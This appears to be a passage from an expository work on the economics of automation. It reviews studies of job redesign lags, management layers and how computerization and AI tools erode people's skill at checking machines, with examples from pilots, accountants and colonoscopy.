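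In British workplaces that had reorganized, the share of pay going to unskilled manual workers fell by 5.6 percentage points more than in similar workplaces that had not. In France the difference was 1.6 points. The British estimate looks too large. About 38% of the workplaces had reorganized, so reorganization alone would imply an average fall of 2.1 points (0.38 × 5.6), but the actual average fall was 1.2 points. Either the estimate is too high or something else was raising unskilled workers' share of pay. By the same calculation, delayering (removing layers of management) accounts for about a third of the fall in France.

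Managers might also have called layoffs a "reorganization". Caroli and Van Reenen tested this by separating workplaces that grew from those that shrank. The effect was stronger in the growing ones, the opposite of what relabeled layoffs would produce.

Caroli and Van Reenen found much less support for the idea that computers and reorganization bring larger gains when combined. The two tended to occur in the same places. In British workplaces that had reorganized, 18% of workers used new microelectronic technology in 1984, compared with 10% elsewhere. But the combination had no consistent effect on the mix of skills in Britain or France, and no clear effect on productivity in France, the only country with the necessary data. The British survey covered only reorganizations without new equipment, so it may have missed some combined projects. The French survey question had no such restriction,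 but the French results were no clearer. They still believe that computers and reorganization are complementary and say they need better measures to show it.

Skill made a clearer difference. Among 289 French firms, the effect of delayering on growth depended on how many unskilled manual workers the firm employed:

extra growth in value added (% a year) = 3.7 − 0.114 × percentage of unskilled manual workers

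After delayering, *value added* (the value of a firm's output minus the materials and services it buys) grew 3.7% a year faster in a firm with no unskilled manual workers and about 2.6% faster in one with 10%. When unskilled manual workers made up more than roughly 32% of the workforce, firms that removed layers did worse than firms that kept them, but only 31 workplaces in the sample were in that position.

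Firms also reorganized more often where skilled workers were cheaper. British workplaces were about 9 percentage points less likely to reorganize in regions where the pay gap between more and less educated workers was 10% wider. The French estimate was about 11 points but less certain. This suggests that firms with the same computers might reorganize at different times because they hire from different local labor markets.

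Caroli and Van Reenen explain the link with skill partly by arguing that errors become more likely when a firm removes the people who monitored others, and that skilled workers make fewer errors. The surveys did not record errors, so this part of their argument is untested. The surveys also cover workplaces rather than people. Battisti, Dustmann and Schoenberg (2024) note that studies of this kind do not follow workers' careers, so they cannot show what became of the unskilled workers, unlike the study of telephone operators.

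### New machines in valve plants

Firms in different industries differ in many ways that a survey cannot capture. Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2005), in *How Does Information Technology Really Affect Productivity*, avoided much of this problem by studying only plants that make valves, which share a production technology. They measured what each plant made, how long each stage of production took, what skills the plant needed and how productive it was.

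*How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity* (2007) found that valve plants that bought new computer-based equipment spent less time setting up machines, running them and inspecting the valves. These plants also began to make more customized valves.

Shorter setups help explain the change in products. Suppose it takes five hours to set up a machine and ten minutes to make each valve. In a batch of 100, each valve takes 13 minutes including its share of the setup, but in a batch of 10 it takes 40. If the setup takes one hour, a valve in a batch of 10 takes 16 minutes, so small custom orders cost much less than before.

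The valve plants changed what they made, unlike MacroMed, where workers kept running flexible machines in long batches. They seem to have changed their workforces too. *International Differences in the Adoption and Impact of New Information Technologies* (Bartel, Ichniowski and colleagues, 2009) compared American and British plants and found that the equipment had almost identical effects on efficiency in the two countries. In both, plants that adopted it also needed machine operators with more technical and problem-solving skills, and introduced new personnel practices to support those skills.

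Similar results in two countries make it less likely that one country's labor laws or management habits explain the pattern. But the new skills and practices only coincided with the new machines. A plant that had already decided to sell custom valves might buy the equipment and retrain its operators for that reason. The results also come from a single industry in which flexible machines are especially useful.

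### Information tools and communication tools

Studies that measure a firm's total spending on computers group together tools that may have opposite effects on where decisions are made. In Garicano's theory of hierarchies, decisions move down when knowledge becomes easier to get and up when communication becomes easier. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues tested this theory in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2010; journal version 2014), using data on manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries.

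They first had to extend the theory, because a plant manager works in two hierarchies at once. The manager is at the top of the one that makes the goods, and answers questions that workers cannot. The same manager is at the bottom of another, which decides on investment, hiring, new products and marketing, and may have to refer those decisions to headquarters. Bloom and colleagues asked who made each kind of decision and compared the answers with the software the firm used:

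| Tool | What it makes cheaper | What Bloom and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise systems | Information for managers | Plant managers decide more |
| Computer-aided design and manufacturing | Information for production workers | Workers decide more, and plant managers supervise more people |
| Internal networks | Asking someone higher up | Workers and plant managers decide less, with no clear effect on spans |

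Bloom and colleagues give the example of a factory that makes exhausts and loses its filter supplier to a fire. With an enterprise system, the plant manager can see how many filters are left and which orders are most urgent, and can look up other suppliers without calling headquarters. Computer-aided design lets the production team design and make the prototype, whereas engineers from headquarters used to visit the factory to supervise the first small production run. An internal network, by contrast, lets specialists at headquarters see early signs of a fault and decide what to do, so the plant needs less expertise.

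The other explanations they considered fit these results less well. If computers had mainly taken over workers' routine tasks, production workers would have made a smaller share of the decisions, not a larger one. If all these tools had mainly helped units coordinate, networks should also have moved decisions to lower levels.

To test for causation, Bloom and colleagues used *instrumental variables*, which affect whether a firm gets a technology but have no other influence on the outcome. Their instrument for enterprise systems was a firm's distance from the birthplace of SAP, the largest vendor, because new technologies tend to spread outward from where they begin. Their instrument for networks was the cost of telecommunications, which differs between countries because of regulation. Expensive lines should matter most in industries that depend heavily on networks, so the researchers could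 compare those industries with others in the same country. Both methods strengthened the original results.

The distance measure is valid only if being close to SAP affects delegation solely through the software. Many of the closest firms are German, and German firms might delegate more or less for unrelated reasons. Bloom and colleagues control for education, but education is only one such reason. How the tools are classified is also debatable, since an enterprise system gives both headquarters and the plant manager access to a plant's data. Bloom and colleagues present survey evidence that these systems mainly make information easier to get. Still, a company could use the same software to reduce local autonomy, as one of the executives Davenport interviewed intended, so the average result does not predict what one firm will do.

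### Fewer layers and fewer managers

In 2006, Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf reported that large American firms were getting flatter. They used a consulting firm's survey of about 300 companies between 1986 and 1999, which recorded who reported to the chief executive and other top executives. The survey covered only the top of each hierarchy, so a firm could have removed a layer near the chief executive while adding one on the factory floor.

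During the years the survey covers, companies were linking their computers and installing enterprise systems, but foreign competition was also growing. Guadalupe and Wulf's *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition* uses data on large American firms from the same years and treats trade liberalization as a natural experiment. More competition led firms to remove positions between the chief executive and division managers, have more people report directly to the chief executive, and raise division managers' pay. At least some of the flattening therefore came from competition, and comparing only the trends in layers and computers would wrongly attribute all of it to computers.

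An organization chart with fewer layers also does not show who makes the decisions. A chief executive who removes the layer above division managers may be giving them more freedom or supervising them more closely.

Dixon, Hong and Wu (2021), in *The Robot Revolution*, used Canadian data to study how robots affect employment and management. Statistics Canada had already published a detailed version, *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020). Canada makes very few robots, so Dixon could use customs records of imports to identify the firms that bought them. One dataset covered the total employment of 168,729 firms between 2000 and 2015. Another came from a survey of 3,981 workplaces between 2001 and 2006, which recorded the number of managers and workplace practices, including who made certain decisions.

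Employment at firms that bought robots was 6% above its starting level the year before the first purchase, 17% above it in the year of the purchase and 21% above it five years later. These firms hired more low-skilled and high-skilled workers but employed fewer middle-skilled workers, such as technicians and machinists. In workplaces with robots, the number of managers fell to about half its 2001 level by 2003 and was still at that level in 2006. In workplaces without robots, it was only 5% below its 2001 level in 2006. Firms with robots hired fewer managers and lost more of them, and the managers who stayed supervised more people.

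These managers also made fewer of the decisions. Decisions about training moved down to ordinary employees, and the choice of production technology moved up to owners or headquarters. If firms had only been cutting surplus managers, we might have expected the remaining ones to take over their colleagues' decisions.

Dixon suggests that robots reduce the need for supervision because they repeat a process accurately and don't get tired or cut corners. Low-skilled work also tends to be standardized, which makes it easier to monitor, sometimes by computer. At Amazon, for example, a system tracks warehouse workers' productivity and recommends warnings and dismissals.

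Firms that want fewer managers might buy robots as part of the same plan, so Dixon looked at what employers said about their priorities. Firms that bought robots put more emphasis on quality, but buying robots had no clear link to the emphasis they put on cutting labor costs. Dixon also compared robot buyers with similar firms in the same industry and province. The study used an instrumental variable only for total employment, so the evidence that robots reduced the number of managers is weaker than the evidence that they increased employment.

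The gain in employment also applies only to the firms that bought robots. Dixon notes that these firms may have grown at the expense of competitors that did not buy robots, which would help explain why studies of whole industries have found that robots reduce employment.

### Telephone exchanges and Canadian factories

After a telephone exchange went automatic, the number of workers per manager fell, whereas it rose in Canadian workplaces with robots:

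| | Telephone companies after dial service | Canadian employers after buying robots |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | Fell about 23% | Rose |
| Managers | Rose about 9% | Fell by about half in two years |
| Span of control | Fell by about 13 workers, from an average of 22 | Widened |
| Main group replaced | Operators | Middle-skilled workers |

The two studies measured spans differently. The telephone figure is the number of telephone workers in a city divided by the number of managers. The Canadian survey asked managers how many people they supervised, including indirect subordinates. By that measure, a manager's span can grow when the firm hires more people lower down, even if nobody new reports to the manager directly. But the number of managers also moved in opposite directions in the two studies, so the difference in measurement is unlikely to fully explain the conflicting results.

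Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the telephone result to the loss of operators, who were easy to supervise in large groups. Losing them lowers the average span even if every remaining supervisor has as many people as before. Suppose a company has 200 operators with five supervisors, and 40 technicians and clerks with another five, for an average of 24 workers per supervisor. If the company replaces 80 operators with machines and needs two fewer supervisors, the average drops to 20, although each remaining operator supervisor still has 40 operators.

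The number of managers falls in this example, but it rose by 9% in the telephone companies. The way the census counted supervisors could explain part of the difference. If it counted them as operators, the example would show five managers throughout and a larger fall in the ratio, from 49 to about 33. Even then, replacing operators could not explain the increase in managers, so the companies must have needed more of them for something else.

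The difference may also come from what managers supervised. In a factory, managers spent much of their time checking that people followed procedures and produced consistent quality. Robots did some of the work more consistently than people, and much of what remained was standardized. At the telephone exchange, dial service took over the simple calls and left operators with long-distance calls, inquiries and emergencies. In Garicano's theory, a manager can lead fewer people if those people run into hard problems more often, which would fit the narrower spans at telephone companies.

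Dixon's results on quality suggest that a firm's motive for automating may matter too. AT&T expected dial service to save labor, and telephone employment shrank. Firms that bought robots were trying to improve quality, and they hired more people but employed fewer managers, so each manager had more people to supervise. The difference in motives is not that sharp, though, since AT&T also worried about recruiting and waited for machines that could match its operators. A better test would compare firms that bought the same machine, some to save on wages and some to improve quality.

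## How long jobs took to change after tasks were automated

Feigenbaum and Gross could date the change at a telephone exchange almost to the minute. Surveys of firms are much less precise and rarely show how many years a reorganization took. Published estimates of the redesign lag range from less than zero, meaning the redesign came first, to several decades, partly because researchers measure the lag between different events.

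### Which dates to compare

Suppose an engineer invents an invoice-reading machine in 2000. The first company uses it in 2004, and the typical company buys one in 2014 and redesigns its clerks' jobs by 2017. By 2021 economists can see the gain in national productivity figures. The lag from invention to productivity gain is 21 years, but the typical company took only three years to redesign jobs after buying the machine. The rest is mostly the time the machine took to spread. The 89 years between Strowger's invention and AT&T's last manual exchange also include the time the technology took to spread.

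Other choices make the lag look too short. A consultant might write about one eager company that bought the machine in 2004 and redesigned its jobs in 2005. Or a researcher might visit ten companies in 2016, two years after they all bought the machine, and find that three have redesigned their jobs, after an average of one year. Concluding that redesign takes a year would be a mistake, because the average leaves out the seven companies that have not finished. This mistake is easiest to make with a new technology, because slower companies have not yet had time to redesign their jobs.

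Few studies record both first use and redesign in the same organization.

### Electric motors and factory layout

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that people could have said the same about electricity in 1900. Power stations had opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share took about another twenty years to reach half.

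In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that ran along the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shafts ran, and owners built factories several stories high to keep the shafts short. At first, many owners who bought electric motors used each one to drive a group of machines and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some power, but the work stayed much the same.

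Later, engineers gave each machine its own motor, so it could stand anywhere. Factories could then arrange machines in the order materials moved through production, use lighter, single-story buildings, and rearrange one department without stopping the others. In the 1920s, productivity in American manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade. David found that growth in motor capacity accounted statistically for about half of this acceleration.

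Owners had little reason to scrap a steam-powered plant that still worked, and electricity was expensive until the power companies expanded. Much of the forty-year delay was therefore the time motors took to spread and old buildings took to wear out. A company building a new factory in 1920 could design it around motors. David himself warned against taking the comparison with computers too literally. The delay is good evidence that an economy can take a generation to benefit from a new technology, but it does not show how long one factory took to change its jobs.

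### Computers over one year and over seven

Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 to see whether computers also took time to raise productivity. They calculated how much of each firm's output growth remained after accounting for growth in its labor and ordinary equipment, then tested whether this remainder was larger in firms whose stock of computers had grown faster. They measured changes first over one year and then over longer periods, up to seven years.

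Over one year, computers earned about what they cost. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large.

In a 2000 draft of the paper, the average firm produced about $1 billion a year in value added, and its computers cost roughly 1% of that, or $10 million a year. Adding 10% more computers would cost another $1 million a year. By one calculation, the one-year estimate implies that this would add about $0.9 million a year in output, and the seven-year estimate implies about $4.4 million.

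Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the difference to the organizational changes that firms make over several years to get more out of their computers. They found no such rise for research and development, so the pattern does not seem to apply to every kind of investment in innovation. But they did not observe the reorganizations, and other causes could produce the same numbers.

Measurement error may explain part of the fivefold rise. A firm's stock of computers may change only a little in one year, so mistakes in recording it can hide much of the effect. Over seven years, the real change is much larger than the mistakes. Using instrumental variables, which can correct for this, raised the draft's estimates for periods of one to three years but not for longer periods. In one version, most of the rise came between the first and third years. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that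 the true rise was smaller than fivefold and that firms may have needed closer to three years than seven.

The returns also look high because Brynjolfsson and Hitt counted only hardware. If a firm that buys $1 million of computers must spend another $3 million on software, staff and training, $4.4 million of extra output is only slightly more than it spent. The sample leaves out most banks and insurers, which were among the heaviest users of computers.

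### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson later studied how such uncounted spending affects productivity statistics. When firms adopt a technology with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity or computers, they also have to train people and design new procedures. Accountants mostly treat this work as a running cost, although it is a lasting investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official statistics therefore underestimate productivity growth in the technology's early years and overestimate it later.

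Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, it takes ten of them off production to redesign the work around a new computer system. The redesign costs $2 million in lost output and is worth that much. Afterwards it earns the company $300,000 a year, a 15% return.

| Year | Workers producing | Workers redesigning | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Recorded output per worker |
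|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $10.0 million | $0 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $10.3 million | $0 | $103,000 |

In the first two years, the company's workers were just as productive as before, but some of them were producing a new way of working, which recorded productivity leaves out. The company therefore seems to become 10% less productive and then suddenly 14% more productive. The extra $300,000 in year 3 is the return on the investment in the new way of working. On a graph, recorded productivity dips and then rises above where it started, roughly in the shape of a J.

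The 2018 working paper gives a formula for the error in a whole economy:

growth missed = unrecorded investment per recorded dollar × recorded investment as a share of output × (growth rate of investment − growth rate of the capital stock)

For example, suppose firms spend $4 on reorganizing for every $1 they spend on computers, and computer purchases equal 1% of output. If purchases grow by 30% a year while the stock of computers grows by 20%, official statistics understate productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points a year (4 × 0.01 × 0.10). If purchases later grow by only 5% while the stock grows by 15%, the statistics overstate growth by the same amount. The error disappears once both grow at the same rate.

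Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the unrecorded investment. If a company with an extra $1 million of computers is worth an extra $5 million on the stock market, they attribute the other $4 million to things like training and procedures. After adjusting for the investment that went with computer hardware and software, they estimated that American productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. The gap was 11.3% at the end of 2004, according to a revised version of the working paper, so it was still growing decades after most large firms had bought computers.

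Share prices also reflect market power and investors' optimism, and the method would count some of both as reorganization. People could also use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing technology, because recorded productivity would be weak whether firms were busy reorganizing or the technology was not much use.

The theory still helps in dating reorganizations. In the example, the company redesigns its work in years 1 and 2, but productivity doesn't rise until year 3. Researchers who date a reorganization by the rise in productivity will therefore date it too late.

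### A tax break for small British firms

Some firms reorganized at about the same time they bought computers. From April 2000 to March 2004, the British government let small firms deduct the full cost of computers, software and some communications equipment from their taxable profits in the year of purchase. A firm usually qualified if it had no more than 50 employees. Gaggl and Wright, in *A Short-Run View of What Computers Do*, compared firms just below this limit with those just above it.

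A firm with 49 employees is probably much like one with 52, so a sudden difference at the limit is likely to come from the tax break. Gaggl and Wright found no sign that firms had stayed small in order to qualify. Spending on vehicles, land and buildings did not jump at the limit, as it might have if firms just below it simply had more money to invest.

Firms just below the limit spent about £71,000 a year more on software and £13,000 more on hardware than firms just above it. Their managers, professionals and technicians earned about £42 a week more and worked half an hour longer. Their sales and clerical staff earned about £9 a week less and worked half an hour less, though these two results are only weakly significant. Manual workers saw no clear change.

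In a separate survey, firms reported whether they had made major organizational changes between 2002 and 2004. Firms below the limit were more likely to have adopted advanced management techniques and to have changed their organizational structure. So at least some firms reorganized within four years of the start of the tax break, and perhaps in the same year they bought their computers.

By 2005 the gaps in investment and pay had disappeared, and firms on either side of the limit were equally likely to report reorganizing between 2006 and 2008. Gaggl and Wright call this result "something of a mystery." Larger firms may have caught up by raising pay to compete for the same workers. Some small firms may also have given up their new practices, since small firms were more likely to report abandoning innovations after the tax break ended.

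Gaggl and Wright could not link the survey on reorganization to the data on investment, so they could not check that the same firms bought computers and reorganized. The tax break may also have led firms to bring forward purchases they already had in mind. If so, firms could have planned the reorganization along with the purchase, as Cabot Bank's exceptions department did, and the lag would look short because most of the planning came before the purchase. A firm with 50 people also has fewer departments and managers to rearrange than the large corporations Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied.

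### Waiting for a recession

The firms Gaggl and Wright studied seem to have been quicker to add skilled work than to cut routine work. Firms may make most of those cuts in recessions. According to Gaggl and Wright, a 2012 paper by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that about 92% of the routine jobs lost in the United States since the 1980s disappeared within 12 months of a recession.

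This could happen even if the technology improved smoothly. A company may not want to lay off clerks or interrupt their work to reorganize it while orders are coming in, but when orders fall, some of the clerks have little to do anyway. A company that bought accounting software in 1992 might then keep its clerks for nine years, until the recession of 2001, while one that bought the same software in 2000 would keep them for a year. Neither lag would reflect how hard the work was to redesign.

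In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels examined 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011 to test whether technology had the same effect elsewhere. Outside the United States, employment did not recover more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, and industries with more routine work did no worse than others. These countries had access to much the same technology, so if American firms delay job cuts until recessions, something else about the United States must be part of the reason.

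Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn looked for signs that employers had redesigned jobs by studying the requirements in nearly all online job advertisements in the United States. They compared cities hit hard by the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 with cities hit less hard. In a hard-hit city, advertisements became about 5 percentage points more likely to ask for education and experience, and most of this increase lasted until at least 2015.

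The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, a summary of an early version of the study, gives Hershbein and Kahn's reasons for thinking that firms had changed how they worked, and had not raised their requirements simply because so many people were looking for work. The requirements stayed high after local employment recovered, mostly at the same firms that had raised them early on. Among publicly traded companies, those that raised their requirements more also invested more in equipment. The increases were concentrated in routine occupations, where machines could most easily take over the work.

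Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2020), in *Upskilling*, found that the supply of workers mattered too. Employers' requirements rose more in states and occupations where that supply had grown more. To separate this effect from changes in what firms needed, they used the withdrawal of American troops from abroad, which added job seekers for reasons unrelated to local employers. They estimated that the rise in unemployment explains 18% to 25% of the increase in requirements between 2007 and 2010.

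That leaves most of the increase to be explained by other causes, including the one Hershbein and Kahn propose. But an employer can add a degree requirement to an advertisement without changing the job, so the advertisements are better evidence of when employers wanted different people than of when they redesigned the work.

If firms cut routine jobs mainly in recessions, many experienced clerks leave at once, when the firm has little money to train those who remain. So even if jobs change slowly on average after tasks are automated, a firm could suddenly lose the people who can recognize errors, which would weaken oversight.

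### Cash machines and bank tellers

The first cash machine in the United States opened in 1969, and banks installed them in large numbers in the 1990s. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), the economist James Bessen reports that the average branch in an urban area needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Because branches cost less to run, banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers spent less time counting out cash and more time selling services such as loans and credit cards.

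On these figures, the new branches did not quite make up for the lost jobs. A city with 100 branches and 2,000 tellers in 1988 would have had 143 branches in 2004 but about 1,860 tellers, 7% fewer. Nationally, the number of tellers grew somewhat over the period, so Bessen was right that cash machines did not wipe out the occupation. But he may give the machines too much credit for the new branches, because in 1994 Congress made it easier for banks to open branches in other states.

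The number of tellers then fell from about 600,000 in 2008 to roughly 350,000 in 2023, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Banks had begun closing branches, and more customers were paying bills and depositing checks on their phones. The cash machine had taken over one of the teller's tasks, while online banking removed many of the reasons to visit a branch, much as Ford's new process eliminated the invoice.

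In 2005, a researcher could reasonably have concluded that automation had changed the teller's job without destroying it, but by 2023 most of the growth in teller jobs had been undone. It is therefore hard to say when the redesign of the job that began with the cash machine ended, or whether the later losses were a delayed effect of the cash machine. Online banking was a different technology, and many banks might have closed branches because of it even if they had never installed a cash machine.

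### The lags side by side

Where researchers know when the same organization adopted a machine and when it redesigned the work, the lag is at most seven years, and sometimes the redesign came first. The lags of several decades all include the time a technology took to spread from one place to another. But researchers tend to study organizations that reorganized, so the short lags leave out firms that bought the machine and never changed the work.

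| Technology | In use | Redesign | Lag | What set it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, US factories | Early 1880s | Mostly 1920s | About 40 years, including spread | Old plants still worked, and electricity was expensive |
| Check bookkeeping, Bank of America | 1959 | By 1966 | Up to 7 years | One machine could serve many branches |
| Dial switching, one exchange | Night of the cutover | Over the 2 to 3 years before | None or negative | Numbers, telephones and equipment had to be ready in advance |
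| Dial switching, all of AT&T | 1919 | 1978 | 59 years, nearly all spread | Machines saved little in small towns |
| Check imaging, Cabot's deposit department | 1994 | By 1998 | Up to 4 years | The vendor supplied a template |
| Check imaging, Cabot's exceptions department | After the redesign | By the end of 1995 | Negative | Managers reorganized before the images were available |
| Computers, large US firms | Throughout 1987–1994 | Not observed | Gains grew over 5 to 7 years | Probably reorganization, and partly measurement error |
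| Computers, small British firms | 2000–2004 | 2002–2004 | Up to 4 years | A temporary tax break, and few people to reorganize |
| Cash machines, US banks | 1969 | Between 1988 and 2004 | About 20 to 35 years, including spread | Banks installed most machines in the 1990s |

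## What computerization did to people's ability to check machines

However long a firm takes to redesign its jobs, people still need to notice the machine's mistakes. A firm can lose that ability in two ways. People can keep their jobs but lose the skill to judge the work, because the machine now does it and they get no practice. Or managers can remove the jobs or steps in which people checked the work, so the remaining staff's skill makes little difference. Training can restore lost skills, but it doesn't bring back checks that managers have removed.

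Neither loss is inevitable. Telephone companies, for instance, employed slightly more inspectors after dial service arrived.

### Operators who stop operating

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains how people lose skill, using process industries and some examples from aviation. Engineers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. That usually means watching the automatic system and, if it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

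An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills like this fade without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring an automated process may have become a beginner again. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

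Operators' knowledge of the process fades too. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. In 1983 many of the people watching automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, a plant might run safely for twenty years and develop problems only when its older operators retired.

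Operators also lose track of the plant's current state. Those who ran a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who takes over when the computer fails doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge thought that watching an automated machine was close to impossible. Experiments had shown that even a motivated person cannot pay attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can do that without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, no operator can check each decision as the computer makes it, and can at best judge whether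 the results look acceptable.

She suggested several remedies. Operators could run the process by hand for a short time each shift or, if that was impossible, practice on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too late. Where a person has to monitor a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed the person can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

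The paper draws on earlier experiments and examples from plants, but it does not measure how much skill any group of operators had lost. Later researchers tested parts of its argument.

### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots are a good test because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising automatic systems. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off one system after another.

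The researchers tested steering by removing the autopilot and the display that shows pilots how to move the controls, but they left the programmed route. They tested navigation by removing the flight management computer, which stores the route and moves the aircraft from one leg to the next, so the pilots had to find their way with radio beacons and a paper chart. The test included a missed approach, in which the crew abandons a landing at a set point and flies away on a set heading.

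| Task without the automatic system | Errors |
|---|---|
| Steering: stay on course during the arrival | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Steering: hold the assigned speed during the arrival | 7 of 48 assignments |
| Steering: hold the assigned altitude during the arrival | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Navigation: tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Navigation: set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 pilots |
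| Navigation: stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 pilots |
| Navigation: recognize the point for giving up the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Navigation: fly the right heading afterwards | 6 of 16 pilots |

On autopilot, the same pilots missed 4 of 48 speeds and 1 of 48 altitudes during the arrival, so their steering was a little rusty, though the difference from flying by hand was not statistically significant. Only 2 of the 16 said they ever practiced without the automatic aids. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error. The pilots could still work the radio equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next, which the flight management computer normally does for them. These errors were also more serious than a slightly wrong speed, since a pilot who descends below the minimum altitude may hit the ground.

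The researchers also secretly turned off the system that warns of instrument failures and then made instruments fail. Almost every pilot noticed the problem. When the altimeter failed, all 16 said so, but only 11 looked at the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, all but one let the aircraft slow down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four times or more. Noticing an error is evidently a separate skill from working out its cause, and a person who checks a machine needs both.

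The researchers had not tested these pilots before they began using automation, so we can't be sure how much skill they had lost. The evidence for a loss is that all 16 remembered thorough training with radio beacons, and none had practiced with them recently. In an older experiment that Casner and colleagues set out to follow up, pilots who stopped flying for four months similarly kept their hand-eye skills but forgot procedures.

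About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their skills if they follow along while the computer navigates. But some people may be more distractible whether or not a computer is navigating.

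More training may not help, either. Pilots who said their airline's refresher courses covered puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than other pilots. The researchers suspect that pilots practice only a few familiar faults in these courses.

### Seven years without doing the accounts

An office can lose skill as well. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studied an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. In 2008 the firm installed software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery.

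The work was difficult because the country's accounting rules and tax rules treated these assets differently. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. The client might write off €10,000 in its accounts in the first year, while the tax rules allow €25,000. Somebody has to record the €15,000 difference and carry it forward correctly every year, for every asset. The software did this, kept up with changes in the law and produced reports in the tax office's format.

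The software also made fewer mistakes than the accountants had. Errors and unclear items in the reports had been common, but the tax office's questions about them dwindled to almost nothing, and the accountants gradually stopped checking. When the tax office did ask something, one accountant copied the software's suggested answer into the reply. Another stopped paying attention during training because the rules were already built into the program.

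The firm had tried to limit the risk by making one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and teaching the others. The software could also explain its calculations, but the accountants hardly ever used that function. Of the four parts of oversight capacity, they had the authority to correct a report, access to the information, and some time freed by the software. The fourth, their skill, still declined because nothing in their daily work required it.

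In 2015 the firm dropped the software to simplify its computer systems. The replacement had no functions for fixed assets, and the accountant who had kept up with the rules left soon after. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been recording the differences between the accounts and the tax figures. One accountant said they "didn't even know" the old software had been doing it. The firm had to bring in consultants from the software company to fix the accounts.

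The accountants then relearned the work on their own from old files, manuals and the law. Managers made outside training compulsory, and by mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Not all of the missing skill had been lost, though, because two of the accountants had joined at about the time the software arrived and had never learned the harder cases. They belonged to the generation Bainbridge worried about, which had appeared within seven years.

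Rinta-Kahila and colleagues relied on 25 interviews with 16 people, only a few of whom did much fixed-asset work. They had no test scores from before and after, so their account depends on what people remembered. The errors are firmer evidence because outsiders found them.

It is less clear that the firm was wrong to automate. According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), its accounting manager still thinks the software was highly beneficial and that complacency caught the team off guard. The software had produced cleaner reports for seven years, and the lost skill did visible damage only when the firm removed it. But while the software was in use, an error in it would probably have gone straight to the tax office, because no one was reading the reports closely enough to catch it.

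### Doctors working without AI

The best-known recent study of lost skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large intestine for growths called adenomas, some of which become cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's work is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

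Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centers that introduced such a program at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program arrived with those in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). All 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of almost 28 years in practice.

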